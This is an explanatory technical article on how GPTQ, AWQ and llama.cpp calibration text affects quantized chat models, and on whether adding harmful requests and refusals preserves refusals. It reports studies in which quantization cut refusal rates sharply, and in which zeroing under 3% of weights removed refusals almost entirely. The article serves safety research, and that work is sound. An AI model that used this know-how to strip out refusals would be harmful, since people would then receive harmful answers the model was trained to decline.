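# Harmful prompts and refusals in the calibration data of quantized language models

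## Quantization, calibration text and refusals

Post-training quantization shrinks a language model by storing its weights, and sometimes its activations, in fewer bits, without retraining it. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a calibration set, a small sample of text that the quantizer runs through the model to find which rounding errors matter. The sample is usually web pages or ordinary chat, with few harmful requests in it. Quantized chat models sometimes refuse harmful requests less often than the originals did. One proposed remedy, safety calibration, adds harmful requests to the sample, with or without refusals after them. Few experiments have tested this directly with plain GPTQ or AWQ, and much of the case for it is inferred from results with other quantizers or other kinds of text.

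### Weights, activations and the 4-bit grid

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by matrices of weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every text. The numbers that a layer receives or produces are called its activations, and they change with every token.

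Most models come with 16 bits per weight, enough for 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16. The quantizer therefore lays a grid of 16 evenly spaced values over a row of weights and moves each weight to a point on the grid. Two numbers describe the grid. The scale *s* is the gap between neighbouring points, and the zero-point *z* is the code that stands for a weight of zero:

*s* = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 15

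*z* = round(−smallest weight / *s*)

A weight *w* then gets the code *q* = round(*w* / *s*) + *z*, and the computer later restores the weight as *s* × (*q* − *z*). For a row of five weights running from −0.30 to 0.45, the range is 0.75, so the scale *s* is 0.05 and the zero-point *z* is 6.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.30 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
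| Stored code | 0 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Restored weight | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Error | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) used a grid of this kind, running from the smallest to the largest weight in each row. Real rows have thousands of weights, and one very large weight widens the grid's gaps for all the others. Many tools therefore split each row into groups, often of 128 weights, and give each group its own grid.

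A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes each) and about 4 GB at 4 bits, plus some overhead. Frantar and colleagues estimate that using a separate grid for each group of 128 weights adds about 0.15 bits per weight, which would be 0.15 GB here. They also left the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the output layer at 16 bits, as many tools still do. The actual reduction can be well short of fourfold. NVIDIA, for example, reports that one model went from 66 GB to 22 GB with many of its weights at 4 bits.

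W4A16, the usual setting for GPTQ and AWQ, means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. W8A8 models use 8 bits for both, and W4A4 models use 4.

### Why the quantizer needs text

The table above shows round-to-nearest, the simplest method, which moves each weight to the closest grid point and needs no calibration text. At 4 bits and below, this can significantly degrade the model. Researchers usually measure the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each next token of a text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

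Frantar and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.34 on Wikipedia text for OPT-175B before quantization. Quantizing the model to 4 bits raised this to 10.54 with round-to-nearest, but only to 8.37 with GPTQ. At 3 bits, round-to-nearest made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, compared with 8.68 for GPTQ.

Calibration text helps because an error in a weight does harm only in proportion to the activation that multiplies it, and measuring activations requires running text through the model. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) showed how much activations matter on a smaller model, OPT-6.7B, at 3 bits. Round-to-nearest quantization gave a perplexity of 23.54, against 10.86 for the unquantized model. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest weights at 16 bits reduced perplexity only to 22.37, while keeping the 1% with the largest activations at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39.

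The choice of text can then change the rounding. In an example with invented activations, an ordinary token brings an activation of 1 to every weight in the row of five, while a token in a harmful request brings 10 to the second weight and 1 to the rest. With the codes in the table, the row's output is off by −0.01 on the ordinary token and by +0.17 on the harmful one. Storing the fourth weight as code 7 instead of 8 rounds that weight less accurately, but it reduces the error on the harmful token to +0.12, while the error on the ordinary token grows to −0.06.

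Quantizers commonly choose between codes by reconstruction error, the squared difference between a layer's output before and after quantization, added up over the calibration text. With one ordinary token and one harmful token, code 7 has the lower error, at 0.0180 to code 8's 0.0290. With five ordinary tokens and one harmful token, code 8 has the lower error, at 0.0294 to code 7's 0.0324, although its error on the harmful token is larger. The argument for safety calibration depends on this effect of the token mix. Only experiments can show whether harmful requests produce activations distinctive enough to matter in a real model, with thousands of weights in each row.

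GPTQ and AWQ both try to reproduce the outputs of the full-precision model (the model before quantization) on the same text, without learning from labels. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far, while AWQ rescales the channels with large activations before rounding. If the sample contains a harmful request followed by a refusal, the quantizer tries to make each layer respond to those tokens as it did before, and does not train the model to refuse. If the copy is good, a model that complied with a request before quantization will still comply. Safety calibration can therefore aim to preserve the refusals a model already had, but it gives no reason to expect new ones, although rounding errors may by chance push a borderline case either way.

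### The usual calibration sets

Calibrating on web text goes back to the GPTQ experiments. Frantar and colleagues drew 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. They chose generic text so that the quantizer had no data from the tasks they tested. Lin and colleagues likewise took a small sample of pre-training data. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe 128 examples of 2,048 tokens (262,144 tokens in total) as common practice and note that earlier work found diminishing gains from adding more data.

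Current quantization tools differ in the calibration text they use or recommend. Hugging Face's Transformers library lets users supply their own text, but its guide, *GPTQ*, highly recommends the dataset from the original GPTQ experiments. The AutoRound toolkit defaults to a sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text for training language models. An example for Keras, a general deep learning library, uses WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, with a comment advising a larger or more representative dataset for real use. llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers, has no default text for its importance matrix, a calibration step that can improve its quantized models, so users have to name a text file.

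Chat data has become common too. vLLM is a widely used project for serving models, and its guide *INT4 W4A16* advises using calibration data that closely matches the data the model will process in deployment. The guide's example for a chat model uses conversations from the UltraChat dataset. But the example in vLLM's *GPTQModel*, which covers a different quantization library, calibrates an instruction-tuned Llama model on plain C4. vLLM's *Choosing your dataset* describes 128 to 512 samples as enough for most models. According to NVIDIA's *Changelog* for its Model Optimizer, the default in version 0.45, from June 2026, is half news articles and half data of the kind NVIDIA uses to turn a raw model into an assistant.

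| Tool or paper | Calibration text | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ experiments (Frantar and colleagues) | C4 | 128 × 2,048 tokens |
| AutoRound 0.10.1, default | Pile sample | 128 × 2,048 tokens |
| LLM Compressor, W4A16 example (vLLM) | UltraChat | 512 × up to 2,048 tokens |
| GPTQModel, example (vLLM) | C4 | 1,024 texts |
| Model Optimizer 0.45, default (NVIDIA) | CNN/DailyMail and Nemotron post-training data | 1,024 samples |
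| Keras, example | WikiText-2 | 256 × 256 tokens |

None of these settings reserves part of the calibration data for harmful requests or refusals. The chat data may include some, but users who keep the defaults don't control how many.

Developers long assumed that the choice of calibration text made little difference to quantizers. Williams and Aletras found this to be roughly true for GPTQ on ordinary benchmarks. They quantized Vicuna-7B, a chat model, to 4 bits with calibration sets from five sources. Its mean accuracy was between 62.7% and 63.2% for all five, compared with 64.3% before quantization. But their tasks mostly tested commonsense reasoning, so a model could stop refusing many harmful prompts without its scores changing. The calibration sets were also limited to web, news, encyclopedia and pre-training text.

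### How a model comes to refuse

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text. Given a request for bomb-making instructions, a model with no further training may well continue with instructions, or with more questions of the same sort. Developers change this in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is often the refusal. A model that has gone through such training is usually called aligned, though the training does not always achieve everything that word implies.

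Some products put a separate filter in front of the model, but the refusals trained into the model itself depend on the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic. A quantizer therefore can't leave them untouched while it rounds the rest. After rounding, the model may answer a request that it had only narrowly refused before.

Most of this training uses a chat template, a fixed format that shows who is speaking. The model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, with special markers that open and close each user and assistant turn. Each model family has its own template. The markers indicate that the model is now answering as the assistant. Without them, the model may process a harmful request like any other text to continue.

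Raw C4 pages have no chat-template markers, so a quantizer calibrated on them never measures the activations that arise when the assistant's turn begins, which is where a refusal starts. vLLM recommends calibrating with the template the model was trained with and, for fine-tuned models, also suggests using a sample of the fine-tuning data. Neither recommendation is specifically about safety, though fine-tuning data that included refusals would bring some of them into the calibration set.

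### Measuring refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate, which some papers call the harmful score, is the share that receive a harmful answer. The two need not add up to 100%. If a model gets 100 harmful requests, declines 85, gives harmful answers to 9 and produces vague or garbled text for the other 6, its refusal rate is 85% and its attack success rate is 9%. This difference matters for quantized models because heavy rounding can damage a model's ability to write anything useful, so the model may refuse less without becoming much more dangerous.

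Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because its wording sounds dangerous. For example, a model might refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill", although the question is about stopping a computer program. A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so a refusal rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. Perplexity and benchmark accuracy measure other aspects of a model's behaviour and cannot replace a test of refusals, because a quantized model can predict Wikipedia text almost as well as the original and still answer requests that the original declined.

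### The choice facing a developer

A team that needs to run an aligned chat model on cheaper hardware might quantize it to 4 bits with GPTQ or AWQ and choose the calibration text itself. It could use a default from the table above, or replace some of that text with harmful requests and the model's refusals. The safety share is the fraction of calibration tokens that comes from these requests and responses. If a request and its refusal take 100 tokens, a safety share of 1% in the usual set of 262,144 tokens is about 26 exchanges, and 10% is about 262. Either amount would be easy to collect.

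Harmful requests replace ordinary text in a calibration set of fixed size, and even if the set is enlarged to fit them, they still pull the rounding towards their own activations, as code 7 did in the row of five weights. That could raise perplexity, lower accuracy on the tasks the team's users care about, or make the model more likely to refuse harmless questions. So the team has to decide whether to include harmful requests at all and, if so, how many to include and how much decline on these other measures it would accept in return.

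## How GPTQ and AWQ use calibration text

Harmful requests in calibration text can affect GPTQ and AWQ differently because the two methods use different information from the text. GPTQ measures how a layer's inputs vary together to decide how to round each weight. AWQ mainly measures how large the inputs are, then rescales the weights accordingly before ordinary rounding. Round-to-nearest uses no calibration text, so safety calibration cannot affect it.

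### GPTQ's objective and the Hessian

GPTQ quantizes each layer as a separate problem. It runs the calibration text through the model, collects the inputs that reach the layer, and arranges them in a matrix *X* with one column per token. If *W* holds the layer's original weights, GPTQ looks for quantized weights *Ŵ* that make the reconstruction error small:

‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

Each token contributes to this expression in proportion to the output error it produces. The expression has no term for the next token, a correct answer or the harmfulness of a request.

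For a single row of weights, let *d* be the list of rounding errors, the quantized weights minus the originals. On a token with inputs *x*, the row's output is off by *d* · *x*. Squaring this and adding it up over all tokens gives *d XX*ᵀ *d*ᵀ, which equals ½ *d H d*ᵀ if

*H* = 2*XX*ᵀ

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error. Each diagonal entry sums the squared activations of one input channel, so it determines how strongly a change in that channel's weight affects the error. Each off-diagonal entry sums the products of two channels' activations. If two channels tend to rise and fall together, their entry is large and positive, and the effects of rounding one weight down and the other up nearly cancel.

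The calibration text affects a layer's rounding only through *H*, so GPTQ would produce the same quantized layer from two different texts that gave the same *H*.

Before inverting *H*, GPTQ adds a constant *λ*, equal to 1% of the diagonal's average, to each diagonal entry. Frantar and colleagues introduced this damping because, on models with more than a few billion weights, accumulated numerical errors almost always spoiled the inverse in at least a few layers, and the algorithm then pushed the remaining weights in wrong directions. Larger models also needed the Cholesky decomposition, a more stable way to compute the inverse.

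As a side effect, damping adds a small penalty for changing any weight, even one whose channel was inactive on the calibration text. If harmful requests rely on a channel that web pages barely activate, this penalty may be the main thing keeping GPTQ from changing that channel's weights a great deal.

### Rounding one column at a time

With the damped inverse *H*⁻¹ in hand, GPTQ goes through the weight matrix column by column:

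1. It takes the next column, which holds one weight from every row, and rounds each of those weights to the nearest point on its grid.
2. It computes each weight's rounding error.
3. It adjusts the weights that it has not yet rounded, so that they compensate for as much of the error as possible.
4. It repeats this until every column is on the grid.

If *w*ⱼ is the weight just rounded and *q*ⱼ its rounded value, each remaining weight *w*ₖ in the same row changes as follows:

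*w*ₖ ← *w*ₖ − (*w*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × [*H*⁻¹]ⱼₖ / [*H*⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

The inverse of *H* covers only the weights not yet rounded, and GPTQ uses a Cholesky decomposition to compute the values for every step in advance. An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, worked on each row separately and always rounded next the weight that would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well on large layers. Because *H* depends only on the inputs, rows rounded in the same order can share one inverse, which makes GPTQ fast enough for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

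A row of two weights shows the correction at work. Both weights are 0.4, and the grid consists of whole numbers. On general text, the two inputs usually rise and fall together:

*H*_general = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

For simplicity, this matrix is an average per token and omits the factor of 2, so *d H d*ᵀ is the average squared output error. Damping would barely change the figures. GPTQ rounds the first weight from 0.4 to 0. The ratio of the two entries of *H*⁻¹ is −0.9, so the second weight rises by 0.36 to 0.76 and then rounds to 1. The result is (0, 1), with an error of 0.088, while round-to-nearest would give (0, 0), with an error of 0.608. The original row adds two similar inputs, each weighted by 0.4, so one input with a weight of 1 approximates its output better than zero does.

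In the original GPTQ experiments, the smallest and largest weights in each row set the grid, so the calibration text had no influence on it. When a tool gives each group of weights its own grid, GPTQ can set that grid from weights it has already adjusted using the calibration text, so the text affects the grid indirectly.

After GPTQ quantizes one transformer block (a set of layers that repeats through the model), it runs the calibration text through the quantized block to produce the inputs for the next. Later blocks can therefore compensate for some of the earlier errors, but only as they appear on the calibration text.

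### AWQ changes the scales

Keeping the weights of the most active channels at 16 bits prevents much of the damage, but mixing precisions within a matrix is awkward for hardware. Lin and colleagues instead multiply an important channel's weights by a factor *s* greater than 1 before rounding, and divide its activations by *s*. The two operations would cancel exactly without rounding, but with it they usually shrink the channel's error. This is because the average rounding error is about a quarter of the grid's gap, whatever the size of the weight, and the division by *s* then reduces it.

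For example, the second weight in the previous section's row of five, −0.07, rounded to −0.05. With *s* = 2, AWQ would instead round −0.14 to −0.15, which is equivalent to −0.075 after division by 2. This reduces the size of the weight's error from 0.02 to 0.005. On the invented harmful token, which has an activation of 10 in that channel, the row's output error changes from +0.17 to −0.08. On the ordinary token, the output error grows in size, from −0.01 to −0.035.

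A scaling factor that is too large stretches the quantization grid and harms the other channels. Lin and colleagues tried several factors on the top 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B at 3 bits. Perplexity fell from 23.54 without scaling to 11.92 at *s* = 2, but rose to 12.36 at *s* = 4. At *s* = 4, the gap between grid points had changed in 21.2% of the weight groups.

AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. For each input channel it computes *a*, the average size of the activation over the calibration text, and sets

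*s* = *a*^*α*

AWQ uses a single exponent *α* between 0 and 1 for all the channels. It does no scaling when *α* is 0 and scales each channel in proportion to its activation size when *α* is 1. AWQ tries 20 values, quantizes the layer with each, and keeps the one whose output on the calibration text is closest to the original layer's. It also clips extreme weights where a narrower quantization range reduces the squared error.

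After that, AWQ rounds every weight to the nearest grid point. Unlike GPTQ, it passes no correction from one weight to another, so calibration text can change a stored code only by changing a scale or a clipping limit. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, AWQ's scales depend on 4,096 averages and one exponent, while GPTQ's Hessian has nearly 17 million entries.

This limits the effect of a small amount of harmful text. Suppose a channel's activation is ten times larger on harmful tokens than on ordinary ones. The table shows the effect on the channel's AWQ scale, with *α* fixed at 0.5, and on its diagonal entry in GPTQ's Hessian, which uses squared activations.

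| Safety share | AWQ average | AWQ scale | GPTQ diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.38 | 10.9 |

These figures come from the formulas and an invented activation, and no experiment has measured them for harmful text. Tests with other texts point the same way. Lin and colleagues calibrated OPT-6.7B at 3 bits on either medical abstracts or company emails and tested it on both. When the calibration and test texts differed, perplexity rose by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ, but only by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, also found that AWQ was less sensitive than GPTQ to the language of the calibration text. In the layer of Llama 3.1 8B that they examined, the same channels had the largest activations in every language, and only the sizes of those activations changed. If this also holds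 for harmful requests, adding them to AWQ's calibration set would probably have smaller benefits and drawbacks than adding them to GPTQ's.

### The importance matrix in llama.cpp

llama.cpp uses neither GPTQ nor AWQ for its own formats, but its optional importance matrix also comes from calibration text. To compute it, llama.cpp runs a text file through the model and records the average squared activation of each input channel. Apart from a constant factor, these numbers are the diagonal of GPTQ's Hessian, without the products of different channels.

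When llama.cpp quantizes a small block of weights, it looks for the scale and offset that minimize squared rounding error, counting errors in active channels more heavily. Unlike AWQ, it does not rescale the weights first (*gguf and imatrix*).

Users can quantize without an importance matrix, in which case harmful text can't enter the process. This is risky at very low bit widths, and according to Qwen's documentation, the quantizing program prints a warning if a user requests some 1-bit or 2-bit formats without a matrix. The documentation also recommends text that represents the model's intended domain. Some users deliberately mix different kinds of text. *Importance matrix (imatrix) for Qwen3.8-27B* used 131,000 tokens, about 55% of them from coding-agent conversations in chat format, and interleaved three kinds of text so that each chunk contained all of them. Harmful requests could be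 added to such a mix as a fourth kind.

| Method | What it takes from the text | What the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | Nothing | Nothing |
| llama.cpp with an importance matrix | Average squared activation of each channel | Scale and offset of each block of weights |
| AWQ | Average activation size of each channel, and the layer's output for each trial *α* | Channel scales and clipping limits |
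| GPTQ | Products of every pair of channels | The rounding of each weight |

### Mixing texts mixes Hessians

GPTQ's Hessian is a sum over tokens, so a mixture of texts gives a mixture of Hessians. Let *p* be the safety share, and let *H*_general and *H*_safety be the average Hessians per token for the two kinds of text. Then, per token,

*H* = (1 − *p*) *H*_general + *p H*_safety

The error that GPTQ is designed to reduce splits in the same way, into (1 − *p*) times the error on general text plus *p* times the error on safety text. This split is exact for a given set of inputs. In later blocks, both Hessians shift slightly with *p*, because changing *p* changes how the earlier blocks are rounded.

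In the row with two weights of 0.4, suppose that the inputs move in opposite directions on harmful requests:

*H*_safety = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

The original row now adds two inputs that nearly cancel, so its output is close to zero. Rounding the row to (0, 1) makes the output equal to the second input.

| Rounded weights | Error on general text | Error on safety text |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.088 | 0.952 |
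| (0, 0) | 0.608 | 0.032 |

When calibrated on general text alone, GPTQ rounds the weights to (0, 1), which has about 30 times the error on safety text of (0, 0), the result of plain rounding. If safety text makes up a share *p* of the calibration data, the error of (0, 1) is 0.088 + 0.864*p*, and the error of (0, 0) is 0.608 − 0.576*p*. The two are equal at *p* ≈ 0.36. GPTQ switches to (0, 0) at the same point, because its correction then leaves the second weight just below 0.5, so it rounds to 0.

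If harmful tokens produced activations twice as large, *H*_safety would be four times larger and the switch would occur at *p* ≈ 0.12. In both cases, the switch increases this row's error on general text nearly sevenfold.

The example is built to show the effect, with a very coarse grid and two inputs whose relation reverses completely on harmful text. In real layers, the inputs from the two kinds of text may overlap far more. If the correlation between the inputs on harmful text were 0.5 instead of −0.9, (0, 1) would be the better choice for both kinds of text at any safety share. Harmful text can change the rounding of this row only if that correlation is below 0.25.

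The two Hessians have equal diagonals, so both texts would give the same importance matrix. AWQ's scales would also be the same if the average activation sizes matched. Only GPTQ's result depends on how channels vary together.

Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, measured how much the Hessian changes with the calibration text in three models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They compared 128 documents of generic text with a mixture that added 80 documents of benchmark questions and similar material. Across 18 weight matrices, the Hessian changed by 26.8% on average, ranging from 7.0% to 52.4%. In the two-weight example, the Hessian has to change by 48% on the same measure before the rounding switches. But a real row has thousands of weights, and some of them will lie so close to a rounding boundary that a much smaller change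 can alter how they are rounded.

The leading eigenvector of the Hessian, which is the combination of inputs with the most activity, hardly moved in any of the 18 comparisons, but the third eigenvector pointed in a substantially different direction in seven. Jiang and colleagues did not count how many rounding decisions this changed. Across six models, the added documents changed GPTQ's mean accuracy on ten tasks by +0.23 percentage points at 3 bits and −0.07 at 4 bits, and AWQ's by −0.04 and −0.03. At 4 bits, then, a visible change in the Hessian had almost no effect on ordinary tasks. Refusals could be more sensitive, but these experiments did not test them.

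A small component of the Hessian can still affect GPTQ's results. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. With a Hessian from the first pass only, GPTQ did worse than round-to-nearest on five of nine models. Including four passes improved perplexity in one case from 14.67 to 12.97, even though the first pass supplied 99.5% of the Hessian's diagonal total. The choice of pass changed AWQ's perplexity by only 0.01. By analogy, calibration text with a few percent of harmful requests and refusals might be enough to correct GPTQ if harmful requests use combinations of inputs that general text lacks. The analogy is loose because later passes through a looped model may differ from the first far more than a harmful request differs from a harmless one.

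Some researchers now choose the mixture of calibration examples to represent the behaviour the quantized model should preserve. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026), for instance, selects GPTQ's calibration examples from a pool of answerable and unanswerable questions to approximate a target mixture that represents the full-precision behaviour to be preserved. By the same reasoning, developers would set the share of safety examples according to how much they value refusals, and that share need not match how often users send harmful requests.

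Calibrating only on safety text would be unwise. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) varied the calibration mix from pure Wikipedia text to pure mathematics problems. As the share of mathematics rose, the activations matched the target task more closely, but the quality of the quantized model did not reliably improve. The paper's explanation is that text from a single task produces a Hessian with a few very large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, so GPTQ protects a narrow set of input combinations and distorts the rest. Adding general text raises the small eigenvalues. A calibration set of short harmful requests with near-identical refusals could well have the same problem.

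### What a refusal adds to the request

A calibration example can be a harmful request alone or a harmful request followed by a refusal. Including the refusal matters less than it would in training, because GPTQ and AWQ don't use it as a target.

In the usual chat models, attention is causal, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the full-precision model, the activations on a request are therefore identical whether it is followed by a refusal, a harmful answer, or nothing. During GPTQ quantization, they can differ slightly in later blocks because the response tokens have affected how the weights in earlier blocks were rounded.

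The model predicts the first word of a refusal from the activations at the end of the templated prompt, usually at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A calibration example can include this position without containing any refusal text, but not if it omits the template or stops at the end of the user's message.

A paired refusal adds its own tokens as further columns of *X*. These come from a model partway through a refusal, so they may help GPTQ preserve the rest of the refusal. That could matter if a quantized model tends to open with an apology and then answer anyway. This is an inference from how the algorithms work and does not show how often such failures occur.

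The added tokens also leave less room for prompts. Suppose a request takes 20 tokens with its template and a refusal takes 80. In a calibration set of 262,144 tokens, a 10% safety share is 26,214 tokens.

| Safety examples | Number that fit | Positions where a response begins, as a share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request and refusal | 262 | 0.1% |
| Request only | 1,311 | 0.5% |

GPTQ and AWQ give these positions more weight only if their activations are large, regardless of how important the positions are. Calibration text made up of requests without responses contains five times as many of these positions and a wider variety of requests, but no text from partway through a refusal.

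Pairing a harmful request with a harmful answer in the calibration text would not teach a model quantized with GPTQ or AWQ to comply, but it would use part of the calibration set to preserve the activations that occur when the model is already complying. Some other quantizers add a separate safety loss, which can use the response as a training target.

### Does harmful text use different weights?

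Adding harmful prompts and refusals to the calibration data for GPTQ or AWQ can help only if the model's handling of them depends on weights, or on combinations of inputs, that calibration on ordinary text protects poorly. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it comes from research on pruning and fine-tuning.

The best-known study is from 2024. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing and for little else. Their safety data paired 420 harmful instructions with refusals by the 7B model. Their general data consisted of ordinary instructions and answers, after a filter for safety-related examples. They scored every weight on both sets in two ways:

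- The Wanda score multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input channel's activations over the whole dataset. It estimates how much the layer's output would change without the weight.
- The SNIP score multiplies a weight by the gradient of the loss on the response. It estimates how much less likely the response would become without the weight.

The activation part of the Wanda score is the square root of the matching diagonal entry in GPTQ's Hessian, apart from a constant factor. The weights are the same for both datasets, so a weight's rank within its row can differ between them only if the diagonal entries differ. However, Wei and colleagues calculated the score from response tokens only, so it reflects how the model writes a refusal more than how it processes a harmful request.

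They then set to zero the weights that ranked high for safety but not for general use. These made up less than 3% of all weights, but removing them pushed the attack success rate close to 100%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. When they instead removed the top safety weights regardless of their rank for general use, the model also stopped refusing, but accuracy fell to about 35%. This suggests that many of the weights that matter most for refusals also matter for general use, and general calibration text should already protect those. The case for safety calibration therefore depends on the weights that matter for refusals but not much for general use.

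The overlap was smaller in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. The Hessians that Jiang and colleagues measured show a similar pattern for benchmark text, with an average change of about 32% for the feed-forward matrices and 22% for the attention matrices. If harmful text follows the same pattern, safety calibration would alter the rounding mostly in the feed-forward layers.

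Deleting weights changes a model much more than rounding them to 4 bits, though. A model can need a weight to refuse harmful prompts and still refuse them when that weight has a small rounding error, so the 3% figure doesn't show that quantizing those weights weakens refusals.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) later questioned whether a stable set of safety weights exists. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, they repeated the scoring with ten safety datasets on four chat models. For each method, they divided the number of weights selected with all ten datasets by the number selected with at least one, so a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

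| Score | Agreement across ten safety datasets | After removing weights important for general use |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to find a stable region that does not depend on the dataset. Their measure is strict because a weight counts as shared only if every dataset selects it, and random selections of a few percent of the weights would have almost no overlap. The Wanda results therefore show considerable overlap. But much of it disappears when the weights important for general use are removed, and what remains depends heavily on which harmful prompts the researchers used. A calibration set built from one narrow collection of harmful requests might therefore preserve refusals of those requests better than refusals of others.

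Studies of larger units are also inconsistent. *NeuronTune* (2025) selected 2,000 safety neurons and 2,000 general-use neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found both kinds in all 32 layers. Only 64 to 104 neurons belonged to both sets, depending on the selection threshold. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging for safety calibration. It found no set of directions in the weights or activations of five Llama and Qwen models that captured safety alone. Harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions.

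Most of their experiments concern how fine-tuning changes the weights, which has little to do with rounding. Their activation result is more relevant, because GPTQ builds its Hessian from activations. If harmful and ordinary requests produce similar activation patterns, *H*_safety will resemble *H*_general, and adding harmful requests to the calibration text will change little.

Harmful and harmless requests can overlap and still be distinguishable inside the model. Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), and more than half of these classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. A classifier can succeed with a small difference if that difference is consistent, but GPTQ weights each difference by its squared size, so the same signal may contribute very little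 to the Hessian. The signal that triggers a refusal could therefore be reliable but too small to be preserved by minimizing reconstruction error, which would be a problem for safety calibration.

Some quantization researchers have assumed that the separation is good enough to use. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), for example, compares each weight's sensitivity on general and safety data and keeps the most safety-critical weights at their original precision. This changes how the quantizer treats the weights, so it doesn't show that plain GPTQ would round weights better with harmful requests in its calibration set. A direct check, which none of these studies ran, would compute *H*_safety and *H*_general for the same chat model, with its template, and count how many weights GPTQ rounds differently as the share of safety data rises.

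## Measuring refusal loss before changing the calibration set

Safety calibration is worth considering only if quantization has made a model refuse fewer harmful prompts, so developers need to measure that change in their own model first. They can't infer it from published results, which range from losses of 68 percentage points to slight improvements.

### Large losses with GPTQ and AWQ

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reported the worst figures for plain GPTQ and AWQ. The study tested six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights, each at several precisions in GGUF, the llama.cpp file format. It also tested 4-bit GPTQ versions of all six and 4-bit AWQ versions of five. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, and from collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals.

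All 11 GPTQ and AWQ versions had refusal rates 12 to 68 points lower than the originals. In seven of the 11, a standard measure of text quality on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2 points or rose, so a developer who checked only quality would probably have approved them. The GGUF versions preserved refusals much better. At Q4_K_M, a setting with about 4.85 bits per weight, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points according to an AI judge.

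Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) describes the same experiments in more detail. The GPTQ and AWQ versions used groups of 128 weights and the default calibration data. The report gives two refusal rates for each model, one from a program that searches for about 15 typical refusal phrases and one from a judge model, Gemma 3 12B.

| Model | Phrase search: 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ | Judge: 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ |
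|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.6% | 31.8% | 25.5% | 100.0% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.4% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.1% | 59.5% | 36.4% | 91.8% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| Phi-2 | 58.6% | – | 3.2% | 70.0% | – | 41.9% |

The judge also found large losses, but for three of these four models, most were much smaller than those the phrase search found. The phrase search misses contractions such as "I can't". For Mistral 7B at 8 bits, it found a refusal rate of 23.6%, while the judge found 91.3%. The 12-point loss that Kadadekar lists for Mistral 7B with GPTQ therefore covers only the minority of refusals that used a listed phrase.

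Quantization also changed how the models worded their refusals. In Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, the share of refusals that began with the model's most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Across all 45 quantized versions in the study, those with more varied openings tended to lose more refusals (a correlation of −0.78). Some of that correlation probably comes from the phrase search, which counts a refusal as lost if it contains none of the listed phrases.

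A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them. None of the versions that had lost refusals while their quality stayed stable changed category, so the losses are not an artifact of Gemma's labelling.

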